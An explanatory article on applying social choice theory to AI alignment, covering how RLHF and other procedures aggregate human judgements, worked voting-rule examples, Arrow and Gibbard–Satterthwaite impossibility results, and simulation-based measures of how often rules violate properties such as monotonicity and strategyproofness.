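# Scoring AI decision and aggregation procedures on several safety properties at once

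## AI aggregation procedures and the properties they are scored on

An aggregation procedure, or rule, is a function that turns several judgements into one result: a choice, a ranking, a numerical reward or a probability distribution. Elections are a familiar example. AI developers also use such rules, often under other names, to turn many human raters' comparisons into the single reward that guides a language model's training, to merge several reward scores into one number, and to pick one answer from those produced by a group of models.

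Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions, judges rules by the properties they have. Theorists define a property that a good rule ought to have (for instance, that extra support for an option never hurts it) and then either prove that a given rule has it or find a case where it fails. Most rules have some of the properties and lack others, so an assessment records which ones each rule has. Researchers now apply this method to AI training. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) made the general case for it in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, warning that ad hoc ways of combining conflicting feedback may marginalise whole groups of the people a system affects. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) builds on the fact that two methods of training on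 human preferences closely resemble voting rules.

### Three places where AI systems aggregate

The best-studied case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Conitzer and colleagues described in 2024 as the primary strategy of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google for making pretrained language models more capable and controllable. A pretrained model writes two responses to a prompt, and a human annotator marks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model that aggregates many such comparisons, made by many annotators, into one numerical score for any response, including responses no annotator saw. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score well.

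The usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

With equal scores the chance is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 makes it 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 makes it 88. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, each record holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, and training minimises

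$$\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))\big)\Big).$$

A record adds almost nothing to this sum when the preferred response is far ahead. When the preferred response is far behind, the record adds roughly the size of the gap, so the fit adjusts to reduce those gaps first.

The formula assumes that people all perceive the same underlying quality, with some noise. This is reasonable for annotators checking arithmetic but not for annotators judging a reply about abortion. Halpern and colleagues point out that when annotators hold different values, the fit still produces one score per response, which settles their dispute by a rule that nobody openly chose. Constitutional AI, in which a second model compares the responses using written principles, moves this problem to the choice of principles, since somebody must still combine people's views on what those should be.

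Reinforcement learning can amplify small errors in the reward. It usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability for a response is proportional to the starting probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 10$ and about 148 times as likely at $\beta = 50$. A reward that scores the worse response higher by even this small margin can therefore produce a model that almost always prefers it to the better one.

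Developers also aggregate across criteria. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives the example of a model that should be helpful, harmless and honest at once. Each response gets a score on each criterion, and the simplest way to combine them is a weighted average. Suppose a bold reply scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and a careful reply scores 0.5 and 0.7. The careful reply wins 0.60 to 0.55 with equal weights, but the bold reply wins 0.69 to 0.56 if helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3. According to the chapter, treating each criterion separately works only if people's views on one do not depend on the others, and a very helpful answer may by its nature carry some risk of harm.

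Aggregation can also happen at answer time. A developer can put the same question to several models, or several times to one model, and combine the replies. Each model may give one answer, in which case the most common answer can win, or it may rank all the candidate answers. The output is the one answer the user sees. Numbers and multiple-choice letters are easy to count, but free text is harder because two models seldom word the same answer alike, so someone has to decide which answers are the same before counting.

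The vocabulary of voting fits all of these cases. A voter is anything that supplies a judgement, such as an annotator, a scoring criterion or a model. The options are what the voters judge, usually responses. A ballot is one voter's ranking of the options, and a profile is the full set of judgements that a rule receives on one occasion.

### Four rules on one profile

Plurality counts only first places, and the option with the most wins. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, so a ballot with three options awards 2, 1 and 0 points. Instant runoff, called the Hare rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, works in rounds. If no option has more than half of the first places, the option with the fewest is eliminated, each of its ballots passes to the next remaining option on that ballot, and the first places are counted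 again.

Minimax judges each option by its worst head-to-head contest. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, write this worst result as

$$u_i = \min_{y \neq y_i} P(y_i \succ y),$$

the smallest share of voters that option $y_i$ gets against any rival, and the option with the largest $u_i$ wins.

Suppose seventeen annotators rank three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt:

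| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 5 | C | A | B |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |

Head to head, A beats B by 11 to 6, B beats C by 12 to 5, and C beats A by 9 to 8. Each annotator is perfectly consistent and the group goes round in a circle. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, and it means that the profile has no Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. The rules still have to return something:

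| Option | First places | Borda points | Worst head-to-head share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 19 | 8 of 17, against C |
| B | 6 | 18 | 6 of 17, against A |
| C | 5 | 14 | 5 of 17, against B |

A wins under Borda and minimax. A and B tie under plurality. Under instant runoff, C drops out first, its five ballots pass to A, and A beats B 11 to 6.

No Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce these votes exactly. To match each contest, A's reward would have to exceed B's by 0.61, B's would have to exceed C's by 0.88, and C's would have to exceed A's by 0.12. Differences around a loop must sum to zero, but these sum to 1.6, so the fitted rewards can only approximate the votes. If every response can take any score and annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank the responses in Borda order. Halpern and colleagues trace this link back through several rediscoveries.

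Pairwise comparisons also limit which rules a developer can use. Borda and minimax need only the head-to-head totals. Plurality and instant runoff require voters' first choices, which can't be recovered from the totals. Kim and colleagues note that two populations with different first choices can produce identical totals. Instant runoff is therefore an option when voters submit full rankings, as models might when they rank each other's answers, but not in standard RLHF.

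The three rules' agreement on A is partly luck. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, in which four rank the options A,B,C, four A,C,B, nine B,C,A, four C,A,B and two C,B,A. Borda picks C, instant runoff picks A, and both minimax and ranked pairs pick B. Ranked pairs does so by ignoring the narrowest majority in a cycle of majority preferences. Every option wins under some respectable rule, so whoever chooses the rule determines the response.

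### Properties that a single profile can test

Pareto optimality, the weakest requirement, requires a rule to rank one option above another if every voter prefers it. Borda satisfies this because the preferred option gets more points from every ballot. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) applied the property to reward models by ranking responses from highest to lowest reward. They found that a reward model that scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference, even with complete data and an optimal fit. The proof constructs a case where this happens, but does not show that it is common in deployed reward models.

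Halpern and colleagues concede that perfect unanimity is rare among real annotators. They care about unanimous preferences because a procedure that can overrule them ignores the clearest signal it could get. If every annotator preferred a refusal to a working recipe for poison but the reward model scored the recipe higher, training would push towards the recipe even though no annotator preferred it.

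Condorcet consistency means that the rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. The seventeen ballots have none, so the property doesn't constrain the rule's choice there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that does have a Condorcet winner, with 21 voters and four candidates: three voters rank A,B,C,D, five rank A,C,B,D, seven rank B,D,C,A and six rank C,B,D,A. C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. But Borda elects B, with 44 points to C's 38, and plurality elects A, whom 13 of the 21 voters rank last. In an AI system, a failure would mean that the model gives one response although a majority of annotators would choose another available response over it.

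People have long disputed whether that is always a fault. The mathematician Donald Saari defends Borda with a profile of 81 voters that Condorcet himself devised. In it, A beats B by 41 to 40 and also beats C, but Borda elects B with 109 points to A's 101. Thirty of the voters divide evenly among the rankings A,B,C, B,C,A and C,A,B, and three more divide evenly among the rankings of the reverse cycle. Saari argues that such balanced groups cancel out. Removing them leaves 48 voters, of whom 28 rank B,A,C and 20 rank A,B,C, a clear win for B. Condorcet's supporters answer that A is still the stable choice because it defeats every challenger in a head-to-head vote. The two sides disagree about whether a balanced cycle is evidence of how A compares with B, which we can't settle by arithmetic.

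Pairwise majority consistency extends the idea from the winner to the whole ranking. If the head-to-head majorities form a ranking, the rule must return that ranking. The majorities among the 81 voters form the ranking A, B, C, but Borda violates the property by returning B, A, C. The property doesn't apply to cycles, because every possible ranking then contradicts at least one majority. Reward models arguably need this property more than elections do, because an election only has to find one winner, while training also uses the reward to tell a mediocre response from a bad one. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) starts from the finding that optimally trained linear rewards can violate both this property and Pareto optimality, and examines what is lost by imposing the two properties.

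### Properties that compare two profiles

A developer could check the properties above on logged data by looking at a profile and its output. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, clone-independence, monotonicity and strategyproofness depend on what the rule would have returned for a different input, so checking them requires running the aggregation again. For a reward model, that can mean retraining it.

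Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds when the collective order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two. The Borda count violates IIA. If the two annotators who rank B,A,C in the seventeen-ballot example switch to B,C,A, every annotator still orders A and B as before, but A's Borda total falls from 19 to 17 while B's stays at 18, so B overtakes A. A reward model with this fault might score a cautious reply above or below a bold one depending on what annotators thought of a third reply that happened to be in the batch.

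Voting theorists mostly accept some violations of IIA, because Arrow's theorem rules out satisfying it together with a few other mild conditions unless one voter dictates the result. Stanford's chapter gives a weaker version of IIA that Borda satisfies, in which the result for two options may also depend on how many other options each voter places between them.

Clones are options so alike that every voter ranks them next to each other. Under a clone-independent rule, adding or removing a clone never changes the other options' chances of winning. Suppose all seventeen annotators also rank B′, a paraphrase of B, just below B. The Borda totals become 30 for A, 35 for B, 19 for C and 18 for B′. B now wins because it gets an extra point from each annotator for ranking above B′. Instant runoff still elects A, since B′ has no first places and is eliminated immediately. Under plurality, a clone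 can instead hurt the option it resembles. If three of the six annotators who put A first preferred a paraphrase A′, A and A′ would have three first places each and B would win with six.

This property matters more for language models than for most electorates because language models produce many paraphrases. If a sampler keeps returning one answer in slightly different words, that answer's reward can change even though no annotator's opinion of it has. Paraphrases are rarely exact copies, so Halpern and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires that a response and its near-duplicate get nearly the same reward and that adding the duplicate barely change the rewards of the other responses. Standard Bradley–Terry training does not meet this definition.

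Monotonicity means that more support for an option never makes its result worse. Instant runoff violates this on the original seventeen ballots, where A wins. If the two annotators who rank B,A,C switch to A,B,C, then A has eight first places, C has five and B has four. B is now eliminated instead of C. Its four ballots read B,C,A, so they pass to C, which beats A by 9 to 8. Moving A up on two ballots has made it lose to C, the response those two annotators like least.

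These ballots come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses them to show the failure in the two-round runoff of French presidential elections. That runoff is the same rule when there are three options. Borda and minimax still choose A after the change. A's Borda total rises to 21, and its worst head-to-head share stays at 8 of 17.

Non-monotonicity can defeat the usual remedy for a model that undervalues safe refusals. Developers normally collect more comparisons in which annotators prefer the refusal, but under a non-monotonic rule the extra data can make the refusal lose. The problem also occurs outside runoffs. Kim and colleagues call a rule that returns probabilities monotonic if improving an option's ranking never lowers its probability. The voting rule behind RLHF meets this definition, but the one behind Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does not. NLHF doesn't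 use scores and instead looks for a model whose responses no rival model can beat more than half the time.

Strategyproofness means that no participant can get a result they prefer by misreporting their judgement. *Other Voting Systems for Three or More Candidates*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, calls a voting system manipulable, the opposite of strategyproof, if in some elections a voter does better with a ballot that misrepresents their preferences.

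On the original seventeen ballots, instant runoff elects A, the last choice of the four annotators who rank B,C,A. If one of them reports C,B,A instead, A and C have six first places each and B has five, so B is eliminated. Three of B's ballots then pass to C and two to A, and C wins by 9 to 8. By ranking B, which would have lost anyway, below C, the annotator gets a second choice instead of a last one. This also violates IIA, because the winner changes from A to C although no ballot changes the order of A and C.

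Once annotators benefit from misreporting their preferences, their labels no longer reflect what they think, and the reward model learns from their strategic answers. Misreporting is hard to detect in the data because an honest annotator could also submit the ballot C,B,A. Switching to another common rule does not remove the problem. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule always picks a single winner and allows any of three or more options to win, some voter can benefit from misreporting in some profile, unless one voter dictates the outcome.

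### Yes/no marks and measured degrees

Each property must hold for every profile, so a single counterexample fails a rule, and no number of good outcomes is enough to show that it passes. The resulting marks are dependable but rather coarse. The seventeen ballots prove that instant runoff is not monotonic, but not that the failure would occur even once in a thousand uses. Supporters of instant runoff have long argued that the failure is possible in theory but highly unlikely in practice. Miller (2012) tests that claim in *Monotonicity Failure in IRV Elections with Three Candidates* by working out the precise conditions for the failure. His subtitle, "Closeness Matters", fits the seventeen-ballot example, where first places split 6, 6 and 5, as evenly as possible.

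Strategyproofness is coarse in the same way. Instant runoff, Borda and minimax all fail it, but on these ballots they differ in how many dishonest annotators it takes to change the winner. Instant runoff takes one. Borda takes two. If both B,A,C annotators falsely rank C above A, B wins with 18 points to A's 17, while one of them alone can only force a tie. Minimax takes four, because all four B,C,A annotators must report C,B,A before C's worst share reaches 9 of 17 and passes A's 8. One small profile is not enough to rank the three rules, but it shows that rules with the same cross can differ in how easily they are manipulated.

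Kim and colleagues mark both RLHF and NLHF as failing population-bounded manipulability, which limits how much of the output a group can capture by misreporting, depending on the group's size. They also measured how much a single group gained on average by manipulating, using 50 runs that each drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Although both methods fail the property, the average gain was 0.0611 under RLHF and only about a fifth of that, 0.0124, under NLHF, which is the one of the two that fails monotonicity.

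Marks also depend on exactly what is being scored. RLHF has a tick for Pareto efficiency (another name for Pareto optimality) in that table, although Ge and colleagues found that linear reward models can fail it. The two results are compatible because the tick applies to an idealised RLHF, in which each response's score can be set independently and training ends by choosing the Borda winner, while the failure applies to reward models whose scores all depend on the same few parameters. Halpern and colleagues add that even when a reward model has all the right properties, the language model trained with it may lack them.

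Measuring the degree to which a rule satisfies a property, unlike marking it yes or no, requires choosing which profiles to sample. The common measure is the violation rate, the share of sampled profiles on which the rule's output breaks the property. Instant runoff will have a higher violation rate on a sample full of near-ties than on a sample of landslides.

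## Which properties cannot be had together

No rule has all of these properties, and mathematicians have proved that several combinations are impossible. The proofs make different assumptions about what voters submit and what the rule returns, so changing a rule to avoid one impossibility may make it subject to another.

### The theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite

Arrow's theorem, which Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, concerns rules that return a whole ranking. Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, states it for at least three options and voters who rank them without ties. The rule must return a ranking, possibly with ties, for every profile the voters could submit. If it satisfies Pareto optimality and IIA, it is a dictatorship, meaning it always copies the same voter's ranking.

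The conflict between these properties depends largely on requiring the procedure to return a ranking. Deciding each pair of options by majority vote satisfies Pareto optimality and IIA and has no dictator, but on the seventeen ballots it produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that always pick a single winner without using chance. Voters rank at least three options without ties and may submit any ranking, and every option wins in at least one profile. If such a rule is strategyproof, the same voter's first choice wins in every profile. The theorem does not extend to two options, where majority vote is strategyproof.

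### Two forms of monotonicity

The shortest proof uses strong monotonicity, which is easily confused with ordinary monotonicity. Ordinary monotonicity, which instant runoff violates, covers only cases where an option moves up and the other options keep their order. Strong monotonicity, also called Maskin monotonicity after the economist Eric Maskin, also covers cases where voters reorder the other options. It requires that if A wins, A still wins after voters change their ballots in any way, as long as no option that was below A on a ballot moves above A on that ballot.

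The ordinary form is easy to satisfy. Moving A up on a ballot adds to A's Borda points and to no other option's, so a winning A keeps winning. But Borda fails the strong form. If the six annotators who rank A,B,C switch to A,C,B, A keeps its place on all seventeen ballots, yet C's Borda total rises from 14 to 20 and passes A's 19. Minimax also switches to C, which now beats A by 9 to 8 and B by 11 to 6.

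It's hard to call this a fault, since C is now the Condorcet winner. By the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, as stated in Terzopoulou's (2023) lecture slides on voting, a strongly monotonic rule that picks a single winner from three or more options, and lets every option win in some profile, must be a dictatorship. A scorecard with a "monotonicity" column should therefore use the ordinary form, since every non-dictatorial rule of this kind would fail the strong one.

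The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows because strategyproofness implies strong monotonicity. Suppose A wins, and one voter then changes their ballot without letting any option overtake A. If B now wins, the old ballot must have ranked A above B, or a voter with those true preferences would gain by submitting the new one. The new ballot also ranks A above B, since no option overtook A. But then a voter whose true preferences match the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one, which strategyproofness forbids. So A still wins, and repeating the step for each voter gives strong monotonicity.

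The remaining step is to find the dictator. Since every option can win, strong monotonicity implies that an option wins whenever everyone ranks it first. Reny's proof starts with everyone ranking A first and B last, then moves B to the top of one ballot after another. B must win by the end, and the winner can change only when B passes A on a voter's ballot. The voter whose ballot changes the winner turns out to be the dictator.

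To show this, Reny adds a third option, C, and builds a profile in which the pivotal voter ranks A first, everyone else ranks A last, and all voters rank C above B. Strong monotonicity leaves only A and B as possible winners. B can't win, because it would then have to keep winning after every voter moved C to the top. So A wins although everyone else ranks it last, and by strong monotonicity it wins whenever the pivotal voter ranks it first. By the same argument, every option has such a voter. It must be the same voter for every option, since two voters with this power could rank different options first. Reny proves Arrow's theorem by the same steps, with IIA in place of strong monotonicity.

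### Letting chance decide

A rule could also return a lottery, which assigns a probability to each option. This suits language models, which already sample their responses at random. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) determines which of these rules are strategyproof. Voters rank the options without ties, and a rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever utilities are consistent with their true ranking.

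Gibbard proved that every strategyproof scheme is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. A unilateral scheme responds to only one voter's ballot, and a duple scheme can only choose between two fixed options. Drawing a ballot at random and taking its first choice is a mixture of unilateral schemes. On the seventeen ballots, it gives A and B a 35 per cent chance each and C 29 per cent. Drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them is a mixture of duple schemes. It gives each option a one-in-three chance, because each wins one of the three possible majority votes.

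If the scheme must also never choose an option when everyone prefers the same alternative, and there are at least three options, only random dictatorship remains, in which a lottery decides whose first choice wins. Gibbard credits this corollary to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. Despite its name, random dictatorship treats voters equally if each has the same odds of being picked. But it also gives extreme views exactly their share of the output. If one annotator in a thousand ranks a working recipe for poison first, the model gives the recipe in one of every thousand replies to that prompt, on average.

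Random dictatorship also never selects a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose two annotators have opposite favourites, each worth 1 to one of them and 0 to the other, and a third response is worth 0.9 to both. The lottery between the favourites is worth 0.5 to each annotator, so both would prefer the third response, but it has no chance of winning. Gibbard showed that if the scheme must never produce a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one, only an ordinary dictatorship is left.

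A strategyproof scheme also cannot always elect the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each alternative. Brandt, Lederer and Romen point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that this follows from Gibbard's result. Maximal lotteries, the randomised voting rule behind NLHF, always elect the Condorcet winner, so they cannot be strategyproof. Barbera (1977) proved in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* that a mechanism that respects unanimity and uses only limited randomness is either manipulable or dictatorial.

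Annotation data may also violate the condition that ballots contain no ties, because annotators often find two responses equally good. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to ballots with ties remains both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness.

### Whether failures can be made rare

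The theorems prove that a bad profile exists, but not that it will ever occur in practice. Seventeen annotators can rank four responses in about $3 \times 10^{23}$ different ways, and a rule that failed on only one of those profiles would be good enough to use.

Several mathematicians have therefore looked for a minimum share of manipulable profiles, assuming that each voter picks a ranking independently and uniformly at random. A rule close to a dictatorship can have very few manipulable profiles, so any minimum has to depend on the rule's distance from the unmanipulable rules. This distance, $\varepsilon$, is the share of profiles on which the rule's result would have to change to make it unmanipulable.

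In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) took a random profile and replaced one random voter's ballot with another random ballot. If the rule is neutral (it treats all three options alike), the voter gains with probability at least $C'\varepsilon^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of voters and $C'$ is a constant. For other rules the bound is $C\varepsilon^6/n$, where the constant $C$ is so small that the bound is informative only for enormous electorates.

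For neutral rules with $q \geq 4$ options, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved that the share of manipulable profiles is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{10^4\, n^3\, q^{30}}.$$

Neutrality is a real restriction for AI systems, since a filter that bars certain responses breaks it. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, who mention web searches in child-safe mode as an example, removed the assumption and got

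$$\frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\, n^{67}\, k^{166}}$$

for any number $k \geq 3$ of options.

These bounds are tiny. With 1,000 annotators and ten responses, the first is at most $10^{-43}$ and the second at most $10^{-406}$, even if $\varepsilon$ is 1. With seventeen annotators and four responses, the first is about $2 \times 10^{-26}$, which is less than the probability of any single profile, so it adds nothing to the original theorem. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they didn't try to optimise them. These results matter because the minimum shrinks only polynomially, while the number of profiles grows exponentially. They do not show that manipulation is common under any rule in use.

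Manipulation by a single voter acting alone can be made fairly rare. Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality with $n$ voters, the share of profiles that any given voter can manipulate shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many annotators means roughly a tenth of the opportunities. This is because one vote matters only when the leaders are tied or nearly tied. A group that coordinates its ballots doesn't need the race to be as close, and these results don't cover groups.

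Adding voters does not help in the same way with Arrow's theorem. Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, kept IIA exactly and asked how often a rule must then return a cycle instead of a ranking. For three options, Arrow's theorem by itself only gives a probability of at least $6^{-n}$, which vanishes as voters are added. Mossel considered rules that differ from every dictatorship on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of profiles and rank each pair of options each way with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Their probability of a cycle is at least

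$$\delta = \exp\left(-\frac{C}{\varepsilon^{21}}\right),$$

however many voters there are. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the exponent is $-C \times 10^{21}$, so this is again a minimum in principle only. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, raised it to $C(\varepsilon/k^2)^3$, which has the best possible dependence on $\varepsilon$ up to logarithmic factors but still contains an extremely small constant.

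### Restricting preferences or asking for scores

All these theorems assume that voters can submit any ranking. Suppose the options lie on a line, say from 0 (answer in full) to 10 (refuse), and each annotator has single-peaked preferences, meaning that they have a favourite point and like options less the further they are from it. The median rule picks the middle favourite, so if five annotators favour 2, 3, 4, 8 and 9, it picks 4. The annotator at 9 gains nothing by reporting 10, because the median is still 4, and reporting a number below 4 would move the result further from 9. If the rule took the average, reporting 10 would move the result from 5.2 to 5.4, closer to what that annotator wants.

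On single-peaked preferences, the median rule also satisfies Pareto optimality and independence, as Terzopoulou notes, so it avoids both impossibilities. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that a rule that uses only the $n$ voters' favourite points, treats all voters alike and satisfies Pareto optimality is strategyproof exactly when it adds $n-1$ fixed points to the reports and takes the median of them all. Stanford's chapter presents this theorem as a design tool, and the designer chooses where to put the fixed points. For the five annotators above, putting all four fixed points at 10 gives 9, the most cautious of their favourites, while putting two at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median.

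This works only if the preferences fit on a line, and those on the seventeen ballots don't. With three options on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, but A, B and C each come last on some of the ballots. Preferences about how cautious a reply should be may come close to fitting on a line. But whole responses also differ in accuracy, tone and length, and there is little reason to expect annotators to place them all along the same line.

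Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, so numerical scores offer another way round it. If each annotator scores every response on a common scale and the rule adds up the scores, the order of two responses depends only on their own scores, a unanimous preference always prevails, and no single annotator dictates the result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) starts from numerical utilities of this kind and assumes that each person's utility is a linear function of fixed features. It derives training methods that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group.

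Scores are hard to put on a common scale because one annotator's 8 may be another's 6. The obvious correction is to stretch each annotator's scores to run from 0 to 1, but this again makes the weight of an annotator's preference between two responses depend on a third. For example, scores of 6 and 4 become 1 and 0, but if the batch also contains a response the annotator scores 0, they become 1 and 0.67. Standard RLHF doesn't aggregate annotators' scores, even though its rewards are numbers, because annotators supply only comparisons.

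Scores don't prevent manipulation either. Gibbard's original 1973 theorem also applies to ballots on which voters assign grades, as Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* explains. An annotator whose honest ratings of two responses are 7 and 5 can get more influence over the total by reporting 10 and 0.

### What the theorems imply for AI alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that these results fundamentally limit RLHF. From Arrow's theorem he concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers align a model while treating all annotators equally. Two companies with similar annotators could produce differently aligned models because they aggregate differently, so he wants developers to publish their voting rule along with the model.

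Mishra's second conclusion, that RLHF cannot align a model with everyone, rests on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. No rule can accept every profile of preferences, satisfy Pareto optimality and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. In the version of Sen's example in Stanford's chapter, Prude most wants nobody to read a certain book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides about his own reading, "nobody" ranks above "Prude reads", and "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so Pareto optimality requires that order too, and the ranking becomes a cycle. Mishra infers that developers should build models for particular groups of users instead of one model for all.

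Sen's theorem is sound, but Mishra's illustration of it doesn't work. One annotator ranks three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. Their protected preferences put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and the only preference they share is for 3 over 1. Choosing statement 2 violates neither the protected preferences nor the shared one. A conflict arises only when people care about what happens in each other's private sphere. Stanford's chapter argues that such preferences are everywhere in AI, and one of its examples is not wanting other people to see bomb-building instructions.

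The inference from Arrow is weaker. Borda treats annotators equally and violates only one of Arrow's conditions, IIA. Conitzer and colleagues, who cite Mishra, draw the milder lesson that anyone aggregating rankings should relax IIA, which leaves many usable methods. Korinek and Balwit, quoted in aashishreddy's student essay on this dispute, *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, also deny that Arrow's theorem is a reason to give up on aligning AI with society as a whole. They would have AI systems follow preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding loss of life, and fall back on fundamental rights where society is divided. The essay points out that Sen's theorem is a problem for that fallback.

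A more general reply is that these theorems all concern whether a rule works perfectly on every possible profile, while a developer needs good results on the profiles that are likely to occur. Friedgut and colleagues concede in a footnote that no impossibility result can hold for every distribution of profiles, because for any rule we can imagine a population whose profiles are never manipulable. Whether real annotators resemble such a population is an empirical question, but uniformly random rankings are a poor model of them because people mostly agree that a fluent answer is better than gibberish.

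I find this reply convincing for IIA and Pareto optimality, where nobody is trying to bring the bad profile about.

It is less convincing for strategyproofness, because annotators who misreport choose part of the profile themselves. The bounds above are for random ballots and random profiles, so they are a poor guide to what a voter can do if they know roughly how the others will vote and look for cases where a false ballot gets them a better outcome.

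## Measuring how often a property fails

The bounds in these theorems are far too small to tell a developer how many bad profiles to expect from a rule in use. Researchers estimate that number by simulation. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, define the violation rate for this purpose. They write $A(P,c)=1$ if the result $c$ breaks property $A$ on profile $P$, and $A(P,c)=0$ if it doesn't. If a tester checks a rule $F$ for $k$ properties $A_1,\dots,A_k$ on $n$ profiles $P_1,\dots,P_n$, the rate is

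$$\text{violation rate of } F = \frac{1}{kn}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_i\big(P_j,\,F(P_j)\big).$$

To compute the failure rate, a tester chooses a distribution of profiles, draws a large sample and runs the rule on every profile. The tester then checks each result against each property, records 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and averages the scores. Testing two properties on 1,000 profiles takes 2,000 checks, so a rule that fails 30 of them has a failure rate of 0.015.

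A low failure rate can mean that the rule behaves well or that the property seldom applies. Condorcet consistency can't fail on a profile without a Condorcet winner, but Caiata and colleagues still count such profiles in the denominator. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, leave them out. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 profiles have a Condorcet winner and a rule fails to select that winner in 60 of them. The failure rate is 6 per cent by Caiata and colleagues' method and 10 per cent by Hornischer and Terzopoulou's, so comparing rates across studies requires checking which denominator each study uses.

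### Properties that need a second profile

Caiata and colleagues test only properties that a tester can check from one profile and its result, such as Pareto optimality and Condorcet consistency. Checking monotonicity or strategyproofness also requires an altered profile. Each profile can be altered in so many ways that the tester usually samples the alterations as well.

In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) tested monotonicity in this way on their own procedure, which picks the scoring rule whose rankings are most similar across random halves of the voters. They took the option the procedure ranked first, raised it on the ballots of a random 20 to 80 per cent of voters, and ran the procedure again. If the option was no longer first, they recorded a violation. They used 500 profiles of 100 voters from each of five distributions, with 5 to 20 options,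 and 1,392 real elections from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. With ten or more options, violations occurred less than 5 per cent of the time, except when every voter's ranking was uniformly random.

Each scoring rule is monotonic by itself, but violations arise because extra support for an option can make the procedure switch rules. In one of Berker and colleagues' examples, raising an option by one place on a fifth of the ballots drops it from second place to third in the result, because the procedure switches from a rule that counts last places to one that counts first places.

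Random alterations can easily miss a failure. On the seventeen ballots discussed earlier, instant runoff switches its winner from A to C when the two annotators who rank B,A,C move A to the top. Leaving ties aside, this happens only if the tester raises A on both of those ballots and on none of the nine that rank C above A. Picking ballots at random, as Berker and colleagues did, produces that combination about once in 700 tries. Their test therefore estimates how often random support backfires, which can be much lower than the share of profiles on which some particular support would backfire.

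Hornischer and Terzopoulou search harder for failures of IIA, building 256 altered profiles for each pair of a winner and a loser. In each altered profile, voters reshuffle their ballots but keep those two options in the same order. If the loser wins in any of them, the original profile counts as a failure. By this standard, Borda satisfies IIA on 37 per cent of uniformly random profiles with up to 55 voters and five options. The best of the 16 existing rules they tested, the recent Stable Voting, satisfies it on 43 per cent. Testing more altered profiles could only lower these figures.

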